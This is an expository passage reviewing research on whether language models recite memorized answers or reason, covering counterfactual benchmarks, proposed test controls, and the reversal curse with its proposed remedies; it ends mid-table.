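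All the solved problems came from the easiest quarter, which includes tasks such as adding two numbers or counting the characters in a line. GPT-5.4 solved at most nine of these twenty problems, and it needed up to five rounds of feedback on its program's errors to do so. Putting three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. In base 9, by contrast, a few examples had closed most of the gap.

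Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to the languages' rarity. They counted about 685,000 public GitHub projects labeled Python, 2,028 for the esoteric language Brainfuck, and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs read like play scripts. Developers also have no reason to train models on these esoteric languages, since they have no commercial use.

In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda, 70 to 100 percent of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's grammar and could not run. Whitespace programs, for example, often contained visible characters. These are failures to master the notation, and they don't show whether the model understood the problem. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20 percent failed that way, while 35 to 60 percent ran but produced the wrong output. The model usually had the right general approach but made mistakes translating it into code, such as ending up one memory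 cell off.

The prompt included the full documentation of each language, so a careful enough reader could in principle have learned the notation from it. The result therefore shows more than a gap in stored knowledge. But the comparison with Python doesn't hold difficulty constant. All five languages can express any program that Python can, though the program may be harder to write. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands and no variables. To add two numbers, a Brainfuck program has to read them as characters, turn the characters into quantities one unit at a time, and then reverse the process to print the result. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design as well as rare.

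A fairer comparison would use a language that is rare but comfortable to program in. Sharma and Chopra cite one such study, by Wang and colleagues (2025), which used Pyth, a condensed relative of Python. Examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. The Python variant that counts from 1 is closer still, and GPT-4 lost about half of its score when writing programs where the change mattered. None of these studies tested a current model on that variant. The newest systems in any of the tests, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

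## Whether a drop on an altered problem shows recitation

Drops like these support the argument only if its fourth premise holds, that stored answers or narrow procedures explain them better than any alternative. Critics have suggested instead that an altered problem may require an extra skill the model lacks, one largely unrelated to the ability under test, or that the alteration may make the question ambiguous, so that a sensible reply doesn't match the answer key. Other tests support recitation, because models gave the answer to a famous problem when asked a different one.

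### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters turn into another and has to change a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, beat the average student on most kinds of these puzzles. They concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

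Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training, since several web pages discuss them. They put the alphabet in a random order, beginning with x y l k w, and included that order in the prompt.

Suppose that b f z t becomes b f z n in this alphabet, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. Here n comes right after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet writes p d i d.

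Hodel and West also made the steps larger, so that a letter might move two places instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in four of the six types, while 121 students did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles. GPT-3 stayed near its original level on the other two types, in which the solver deletes a repeated letter or puts the given letters in order. Neither type requires finding a new letter in the scrambled list.

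Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of the experiment. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters, and in some problems they replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75.4 percent, GPT-3 48.8 percent and GPT-4 45.2 percent. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did especially badly with symbols. On harder problems, people's scores fell to 36 percent or less, and the differences between alphabets shrank, partly because low scores leave little room for a drop. Lewis and Mitchell also ran a comprehension check like Wu and colleagues'. GPT-4 named the next letter in the new alphabets every time and the previous letter at least 97 percent of the time.

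Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that the models could reason by analogy but couldn't count. In their account, the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the reordered alphabet. If b f z t (6 7 8 9) becomes 6 7 8 10, then p d i c (21 22 23 24) becomes 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s. Language models were notoriously bad at counting the items in a list.

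They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run Python programs. GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of the scrambled problems without code, but with code its score was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The error tables in the preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), list 50 mistakes in 120 problems, or a score of about 58 percent with code. The same system scored 22.5 percent when told not to run any code, so the improvement came from running code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped only a little.

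GPT-4 converted the letters into positions without being told to, writing its own code for this step and using code for nothing else. This is good evidence against the simplest recitation explanation, because a model that had only stored ordinary-alphabet puzzles would have had no rule to apply to the positions. The reply also shows a weakness in comprehension checks. GPT-4 could name the next letter, but when Webb and colleagues asked how far apart two nearby letters were, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time (though the two teams used different versions of GPT-4).

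Lewis and Mitchell reject the defense. They point out that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only to find t, see that n follows it, and do the same with c. If they are right, noticing that t and n are neighbors is part of the analogy, and GPT-4 is using code for part of what the test is meant to measure. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. That's true, but the familiar form here is a run of whole numbers, which is about as common as any sequence in training text. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can convert an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one on its own, but not that it can apply the idea of "next" equally well in any ordering.

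When GPT-4 used code, it missed only 7 of 60 problems that asked for the next letter, the previous letter or the removal of a repeated one. But it missed 14 of 20 sorting problems and all 20 problems that required replacing a wrong letter in a sequence. Many of these wrong answers followed a different rule that also fits the example. If the example changes x k l y w to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the scrambled alphabet, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. The example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j, but that answer counts as wrong. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, errors of this kind made up 39 percent of people's wrong answers.

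Counting can't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. They also tested digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with one empty cell. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. GPT-4 solved 81.0 percent of these when the blank was in the last cell, as in the original test, but only 47.7 percent when it could be anywhere. People scored 71.5 and 77.1 percent respectively. The puzzle involves no scrambled list, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols barely lowered GPT-4's score, to 79.2 percent.

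So GPT-4 did worse with an unfamiliar layout but not with unfamiliar symbols. A likely reason is that when the blank is in the last cell, the model can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, as it was trained to do in pre-training, while a blank in the middle requires it to use the cells on both sides. GPT-4 would then be using a procedure tuned to the usual case, which the fourth premise allows for. But Lewis and Mitchell asked for only the answer and tested no reasoning models, so their result concerns latent reasoning. A model that could write out the grid's rule first might have done just as well on the altered layout.

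### Clauses that might matter

A widely cited drop in scores on school math problems turned out to depend on how one reads the questions. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores varied from one set of numbers to the next and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a clause that contained a number but was supposed to be irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

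If the drop is a sign of pattern matching, the pattern can't be the stored solution to the original problem. The added clause is meant to leave the answer unchanged, so a model that recited the old solution would get the new question right. The models went wrong because they used the clause. They may have learned to use every number in a problem, a narrow procedure that works for nearly all school problems. Or they may have interpreted the clause, sometimes correctly, as affecting the answer.

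In March 2026 a new team repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with added clauses, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause for each of 1,000 problems, following the original researchers' three published examples. This produced 945 usable questions, and the models' scores on them fell much as scores had in 2024.

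The team then had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each clause was irrelevant. It passed only 117 of the 945. In one that failed, officials had later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. If the player had made ten three-pointers, the answer key would still give 30 points, but 27 is the more sensible answer. One that passed was about a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller order. On the 117 questions that passed, no model's score fell by more than about two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

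The scoring rule took the last number in a reply as the answer. A reply that gave both totals because of the ambiguity would therefore get credit only if the expected total came last.

This re-run seriously weakens the 2024 result as evidence of recitation, but it doesn't settle what happened in the original experiment, because Apple's clauses may have been clearer than the ones Claude wrote. The judgments about which questions to keep also varied by auditor. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent, while Claude Opus, as a second auditor, would have kept 36 percent. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop disappeared under either auditor's selection, so the finding is more robust than their disagreement suggests.

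A bigger worry is that both auditors are language models. If language models all tend to see relevance where there is none, the auditors would label as ambiguous the same clauses that mislead the models under test, and removing those clauses would remove real failures along with unfair questions. The basketball clause is plainly unfair, but 828 rejections are a lot to accept on a model's judgment alone. Human readers could settle whether the rejected questions were unfair. The 117 questions are enough to detect a drop of 30 points, though a true drop of two or three points would be hard to detect with so few.

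### Old answers to new questions

If models recite, they should fail when a small edit to a famous problem makes the old answer wrong. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 children's puzzles and brain teasers in Chinese and edited each one to change its answer. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometers apart, drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometers an hour, and meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

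OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1 percent on the original problems and 29.9 percent on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell from 86.5 to 22.7 percent. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points. Longer reasoning made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 26.8 percent on the altered problems without it and 25.1 percent with it.

A reader could easily take "opposite directions" for a typo, because the question goes on to ask when the cars will meet. To test whether the models did this, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems contained no mistakes and to follow the wording literally. That raised o1's score to 41.0 percent, so it probably made some of its errors by trying to fix a supposed typo. But the models still scored 47 points lower, on average, than on the original problems.

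Thirty-two of the altered problems have no solution, and o1 identified them as unsolvable in only 13.8 percent of its attempts. The instruction may mislead here, since stating that a problem contains no mistakes suggests that it can be solved. But these problems don't account for the overall drop, because o1's score on the other altered problems is about 34 percent. Some models did much better on the unsolvable problems when the prompt included the instruction and one example of such a problem. GPT-4.5 rose from 13.1 to 58.1 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3 percent.

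Yan and colleagues made another 57 pairs from pictures, many of them famous optical illusions. In one, a column of identical shaded diamonds seems to get darker from top to bottom, and the edited question asks about the shading within each diamond instead. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91.2 percent on the original picture problems to 17.9 percent on the edited ones. GPT-4.5 and two other OpenAI models scored highest on the original questions and lowest on the edited ones. They were also much more likely than the other models to name the well-known effect the picture illustrated. They seem to have recognized the illusion and answered the usual question about it.

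These results look a lot like recitation, but the low scores could partly mean that the altered problems are hard or work as trick questions. Yan and colleagues required each altered problem to need a completely different solution from the original, so the altered problems are not counterfactual variants. One way to check is to pose each altered problem in words that don't resemble the original.

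Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this with "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that a small edit makes trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two color counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to be one color, the other two counts must both be zero, so two of the starting counts would have to differ by a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

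On the full set of 97 puzzles, every model did better on the hard original than on the trivial version. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 79.4 to 17.5 percent, and o3 had the smallest, from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and in 22 of those o1 gave a wrong answer by repeating the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it got there by working through the original proof and finding that the contradiction no longer appeared. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

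For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic in a different setting. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, 31, 31 and 49 of them, who switch to the third club whenever two rivals meet. These are the percentages of correct answers on those 64:

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
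| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All the models that Malek and colleagues tested this way did better on the reworded version. The problems in the last two columns have the same logic, so the difference between the scores estimates how much resemblance to a famous puzzle lowers a model's score. The difference was 19 points for GPT-4o, 9 for o1 and only 5 for o3, whose gap amounts to about three questions. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that memorized solutions interfere with problems that a model can otherwise solve.

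Recitation also leaves much of the drop unexplained. o1 scored 27 points lower on the trivial versions than on the famous puzzles, and rewording recovered only a third of that. Perhaps the models still matched the reworded puzzle to the famous one by its structure, or answered any question that looked like a riddle as if it had a catch. o3 had no drop on these 64 problems, so the effect is not inherent to language models.

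### False facts in a database

Recitation can also mean answering from stored facts when the prompt supplies different ones. For *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) copied a real database of football transfers and falsified some of the facts in the copy, giving countries different capitals, moving clubs abroad and changing players' birth dates. They asked models 214 matched questions about each database and told them to use only the tables. The matched questions had the same wording and needed the same operations, so this comparison controls for difficulty much better than an edited brain teaser does.

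GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, answered every question correctly in both databases when it only had to read one row of one table. When it had to connect two or more tables, for instance to find the country where a player's club is based, it scored 94.9 percent with true facts and 84.8 percent with false ones. The hardest questions also required it to work out which rows mattered, by putting transfers in date order or counting them, and its scores fell to 77.0 and 58.1 percent. The gap between true and false facts grew from 0 to 10.1 to 18.9 points as the questions needed more steps.

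GPT-5.4-Mini's perfect score on single rows shows that it could use a false fact. On longer questions, it seems to have stopped using the false facts partway through, as GPT-4 may have reverted to base 10 in the middle of a sum. The pattern was less regular in other models. Qwen3.5-9B's gap rose from 1.6 to 20.3 points and then fell to 10.8, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stayed between 5 and 7 points on both harder levels. Wang and Liu didn't ask the models to reason step by step, which might have helped them keep using the false facts.

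Stored knowledge can widen this gap in two ways. A model can answer from it instead of from a false table, or it can help a model that has misread a true table still get the right answer. Only the first is a failure to follow the prompt. Wang and Liu read the explanations behind changed answers and found that they often relied on real-world facts. They left two checks to later work, systematically comparing the wrong answers with the original database and running the models without any tables to establish what each already knows.

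Models do worse still when a question combines a false premise with facts that they have to recall. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. In their main experiment, which used yes-or-no questions about causes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 90 percent right when the premise agreed with stored facts, but close to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, when it contradicted one.

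Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with worked explanations. This raised its score to about 90 percent when the premise added something new, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, but barely helped when the premise contradicted a known fact. This is some evidence against a simple distribution gap, though 160 examples is a small number. Developers also train these models to be factually accurate, and Yamin and colleagues suspect that this training makes them less likely to reason from a false premise. Some of the questions may add to this effect. In one, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand and the question is whether heavy rain helps cacti grow, which a model could reasonably answer for the real world.

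### Controls that a test needs

A drop supports the fourth premise only to the extent that the test rules out other causes. Seven controls would rule out most of the alternatives raised in these disputes.

1. Supply the suspected missing skill and see whether the drop disappears. A tool can do this, as code did for GPT-4, or a table in the prompt. The test also needs a run in which the model has the tool but may not use it. A comprehension check alone is too weak.

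2. Have people solve the altered questions before any model does, and discard those on which careful readers disagree. If people's scores drop as well, the alteration has probably made the task harder.

3. Keep the number and kind of steps the same. The paired databases do this well. A musical transposition or a Brainfuck program doesn't.

4. Pose the same altered problem in unfamiliar words. If the model solves it only then, the resemblance to the familiar problem caused the failure.

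5. Look at which wrong answers the model gives. Recitation predicts a particular one, such as 85 for 47 + 38 in base 9, the solution to the original puzzle, or the real capital of a country. A missing skill or a careless slip should produce more varied errors. This check is cheap, and it needs only the answers that researchers have already collected.

6. Make a change that shouldn't matter and measure its effect. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78 percent either way. A model that is this sensitive to order will show drops that have nothing to do with a changed rule.

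7. Let the model write out its steps, and test it again without them. A drop that appears only when the model has to answer at once is evidence about latent reasoning alone.

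## Facts learned in one order only

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, give the reversal curse an exact definition. It applies to a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B", where A is a name and B is a description that fits only that person. After training, the model reads B and has to supply A. The curse is present if, on average,

P(A | B) ≤ P(A′ | B)

Here P(A | B) is the probability of the right name after the description, and A′ is a random name from the same training sentences. A result meets this definition only if the answer is wrong and training hasn't made the right name any likelier than the wrong ones.

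### Invented celebrities, real parents and reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 people with the name always first and on 30 others with the description always first. They described 30 more people in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts of this kind hold in both directions. They phrased each fact 30 ways in each order they used.

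They then used new wordings to ask about the people whose names and descriptions had appeared in only one order in training. When the question followed that order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time and the right description for a name 50.0 percent of the time. Descriptions are long, and only an exact match counted. When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.0 percent on names and 0.1 percent on descriptions.

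A score of zero can hide partial learning, since the model might have ranked the right name a close second every time. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one in three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of the twelve the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. Larger models did no better. Using ten times as many training documents, changing other training settings and switching to the Llama model didn't help either.

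The model scored 96.7 percent on questions whose wordings never occurred in training, so it had stored more than a string of text. It had a link from the description to the name that worked with new wordings, but only in that direction. The result therefore supports the memorization argument less than the zero on reversed questions alone suggests, because verbatim recall would have failed on new wordings too.

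To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It got 79 percent right, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent in each pair, it named the child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

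This result is only suggestive. Outsiders can't see GPT-4's training text, so they can't check whether it usually names the celebrity first, as the explanation requires. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and a celebrity's mother often is one. Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance, however, which makes this a less likely cause. The two questions also differ in more than their order, because one starts from a famous name and the other from an obscure one, about which the model has probably seen little text of any kind.

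In a last experiment, some Llama models learned instructions of the form "Answer *this question* with *this answer*", and others learned "Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*". The training data had instructions for 1,100 question-answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them it also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. On the remaining 100 pairs, the models that had learned the question first scored above 80 percent, while those that had learned the answer first scored below 7 percent, a score that Berglund and colleagues attribute to chance.

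### The same fact in the prompt

The curse largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave the model three solved examples, followed by a sentence about an invented celebrity, and asked for that sentence's fact in reverse. Three of the four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100 percent in both directions, and the smallest scored 100 percent in one and 96.67 percent in the other.

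So these models can reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt. They fail when they have to recall A from their weights given only B. This rules out the simplest interpretation of the reversal curse, that the model cannot infer "B is A" from "A is B". But the first task is much easier, because the model can copy the name from one line in the prompt instead of retrieving it from everything it has stored.

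Very weak models may fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on statements about fathers and sons. When the sentence to complete reversed the order of the statement, GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name. Even the version OpenAI released, which was trained on web-scale text, did this. Models therefore seem to learn to reverse facts in the prompt with enough training, though the three solved examples given to GPT-3 may also have made its task easier.

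### Why next-word training works in one direction

When a training text says that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", training makes the description more probable after the name. The text doesn't train the model to predict the name from the description, because the name comes first.

A toy case makes the asymmetry exact. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, consider a text of two tokens, A followed by B, and a model that consists of a table of scores. Y(C, A) is the score for token C when the previous token is A, and the scores turn into probabilities in the usual way:

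P(C | A) = exp Y(C, A) / Σ exp Y(C′, A)

The sum runs over every token C′ in the vocabulary. Training on the text "A B" with a step size of η changes the table as follows:

- Y(B, A) rises in proportion to η(1 − P(B | A)).
- Y(C, A) falls in proportion to ηP(C | A), for every token C other than B.
- All the scores that apply after B stay as they were.

With enough training steps on "A B", P(B | A) approaches 1. If the scores after B started at zero, they stay at zero however long this training continues, so P(A | B) is exactly one divided by the size of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 1/50,000, the same probability as every other token. This is the reversal curse as Berglund and colleagues define it.

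Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, had already proved a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer under certain assumptions. They also trained deeper transformers on artificial pairs of tokens. Many pairs appeared in both orders during training, but the test pairs appeared in only one. The deeper networks also failed on the unseen order, showing the asymmetry between directions that the theory predicts.

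A large language model's layers share weights across many facts, so training on "A is B" might in principle also change how the network represents B. Berglund and colleagues sketch why this doesn't happen. The update may well add information about B to the network's representation of A, since that helps to predict B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update depends only on predicting B from A, not A from B.

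They also cite a study by Grosse and colleagues (2023) that estimated how much individual training texts influence the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. When a model was given A and had to produce B, texts with A before B had far more influence than texts with B before A. Likewise, in translation from English to Mandarin, texts with the Mandarin first had much less influence. This suggests that the asymmetry arises in ordinary pre-training and not just when researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people.

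The mechanism also explains why training GPT-3 on other people described in both orders didn't help. Such examples can teach a model that reversed sentences exist, but they never require it to get from "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" to Daphne Barrington. If the failure were an ordinary distribution gap, adding similar cases to the training data should reduce it on held-out cases, but it doesn't. The curse looks like a limit in principle of next-word training on unaltered text.

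### Whether "B is A" follows, and how people compare

"A is B" doesn't always imply "B is A". Socrates is a man, but "Socrates" is not the right answer to "Who is a man?" Jeon and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of a relation and its inverse. If Mary is Tom's mother, then Tom is Mary's child, but swapping the names gives the false statement that Tom is Mary's mother. A model that reversed every sentence it read would make new errors, so not reversing a sentence is sometimes correct.

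The objection is fair against the slogan but doesn't apply to the main experiment, in which every description fits exactly one person. A subtler and stronger version is that language models learn to predict what people write, not what is true, so a model might have drawn the inference without showing it in its answers. Berglund and colleagues concede this but reply that people who write "A is B" often go on to write "B is A", sometimes in the same document. A good predictor of text should therefore give the reversed sentence at least a slightly higher probability after training on the original, and GPT-3 did not.

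People also find backward recall harder. Most of us say the alphabet more slowly in reverse, and psychologists have found the same effect in many experiments with memorized lists. Some think forward and backward recall depend on different mechanisms, since changing the visual layout of the material affects only backward recall. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 could name the line of the US anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But it gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", which is the same pair of lines in reverse. A person who knows the anthem might have to sing up to that point to recall the earlier line.

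But song lyrics and the alphabet have a natural order, unlike a fact about who directed a film. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as a score of zero, though they didn't test people on the invented celebrities.

### Facts filed under a name

Whether a model can use a fact depends on more than direction. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models on the same invented celebrities and added four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score 25 percent. The table gives the range of the six models' scores when they had to get from a description to a name.

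| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The top row shows the reversal curse in open questions, and multiple choice mostly removes it. The bottom row is stranger, because these models could name the person from the description in open questions but did little better than guessing when given four options that included the right name.

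Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to a bias toward starting from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Even when the training text had put the description first, the recalled facts began with a name 70 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model and question. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton. It had started from a name in the list, which did not help it recall a fact it had learned with the description first.

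Lin and colleagues take the top row as evidence that models understand that A and B are the same, but a model can answer these reversed questions using only forward links. If it has stored "Daphne Barrington → director", it can recall the description for each of the four names in the list and pick the name whose description matches the question. The bottom row supports this more modest reading, because a model with a two-way link should have been able to use it there as well.

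### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on facts in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues trained on every text twice, once as written and once backward. Reversing word by word turns "Tom Cruise was born in New York" into "York New in born was Cruise Tom". Because this also scrambles the names, they tried keeping names intact ("New York in born was Tom Cruise") and, separately, cutting the text into random chunks and reversing the order of the chunks.

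The results depended heavily on whether names stayed intact when the training text was reversed. In an artificial task, models saw half of the pairs in both orders and had to reverse the rest. Models given standard training scored zero. Those trained on text reversed word by word scored 95.8 percent when names had two words but 2.0 percent when they had five. Those trained on reversed text with names kept intact scored 100 percent at every name length.

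Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B with reversed chunks raised its score on the invented celebrities from 0 to 99.0 percent for getting from a description back to a name, and from 4.0 to 70.0 percent for getting from a name back to a description. When Golovneva and colleagues used reversed text throughout the pre-training of a smaller model, the effect on real facts was modest. Given a celebrity's parent, the model named the celebrity 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for a standard model trained with the same amount of computing. With ten attempts, the figures were 10.4 and 3.9 percent. The reversed text replaced new text, and the model averaged 47.6 on nine standard benchmarks, against 49.4 for the standard model.

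Another of their tests shows how limited the benefit of reverse training can be. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. After reverse training with names intact, a model given all six facts about someone could produce the full name 99.0 percent of the time, up from zero. Given only the birth date, it still scored zero. The name comes after all the other facts in the reversed biography, so the model had learned to produce it from the whole set, not from any single fact.

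### Filling in blanks

Another approach keeps the training text the same and changes what the model has to predict. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on the sentences about invented celebrities that put the name first. GLM reversed none of the facts after next-word training, but after blank-filling training on the same sentences, the 2-billion-weight version reversed 88 percent of the facts and the 10-billion-weight version 74 percent.

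This is the best evidence on the cause, because the network and the facts stayed the same and only the training objective changed. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama, an ordinary next-word model, to use context from both directions during fine-tuning. Its score on reversed facts rose by about 70 points, even though it again processed text only from left to right when answering.

Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several rounds, in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these (LLaDA and Dream) and three next-word models on facts stated in one order. One set of facts is the celebrities and parents from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, and another, T-REx, covers many kinds of relation. The figures are percentages of exact answers.

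| Model | Type | Parent-to-child facts, reversed | Child-to-parent facts, reversed | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-word | 15.9 | 6.9 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next-word | 0.5 | 1.4 | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Next-word | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

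The celebrities are real, so some of the pairs may have appeared in pre-training data, which may explain Llama's 15.9 percent. Even so, the difference between the two types is large. Dream's developers built it from a next-word model, which may have contributed to its weaker result on T-REx.

Jeon and colleagues found a gap in the usual explanation of why blank-filling helps. If the training sentence is "A is B" and A is blank, the model learns to get from B to A, but with the blank *before* B. The reversed question, "B is ___", puts the blank *after* B, an arrangement the model was not trained on.

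They distinguish what the network stores from how it retrieves it. In a one-layer model, B's support for A as the missing word is α × Y(A, B). The stored strength Y(A, B) doesn't depend on word positions. The factor α measures the attention from the blank to B, which varies with their positions. Training with the blank before B raises Y(A, B), and the model can use the same stored value to answer the reversed question, provided that α doesn't drop sharply when the positions change.

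They tested this on pairs of letters in which the small letter always came before the capital during training. In ten-token texts with the order reversed, a one-layer diffusion model found the small letter 43.1 percent of the time, and a one-layer next-word model never did. The diffusion model's score also depended on how the network marks positions. It was 11.5 percent with one common method and 99.8 percent with another. Changing the training objective is therefore not enough by itself, and a technical choice seemingly unrelated to facts can decide whether a model reverses them.

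### The identity bridge

Reversed text and blank-filling both require the model to predict A when given B. Many researchers concluded that a next-word model could never reverse a fact without such training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) challenges this conclusion using sentences that seem to contain no information.

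They paired up 100 couples at random and fine-tuned a small Llama model, with one billion weights, on three kinds of question. For Alice and her husband Bob, these were:

- What is the name of Alice's husband? Bob. (This one appeared six times.)
- Who is the wife of Alice's husband? Alice.
- What is the name of Bob? Bob.

When asked who Bob's wife is, a model trained only on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob scored zero, while one trained on all three kinds of question scored about 50 percent. Results were similar for pairs of parents and children.

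The theory behind the method concerns which solution training settles on when several fit the data. In a one-layer model, Ma and colleagues show, training favors weights with a small nuclear norm. This is a measure of a grid of numbers that stays low when the rows resemble one another. A stripped-down case with one couple shows the effect. Each row is a person in the question and each column a possible answer:

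| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

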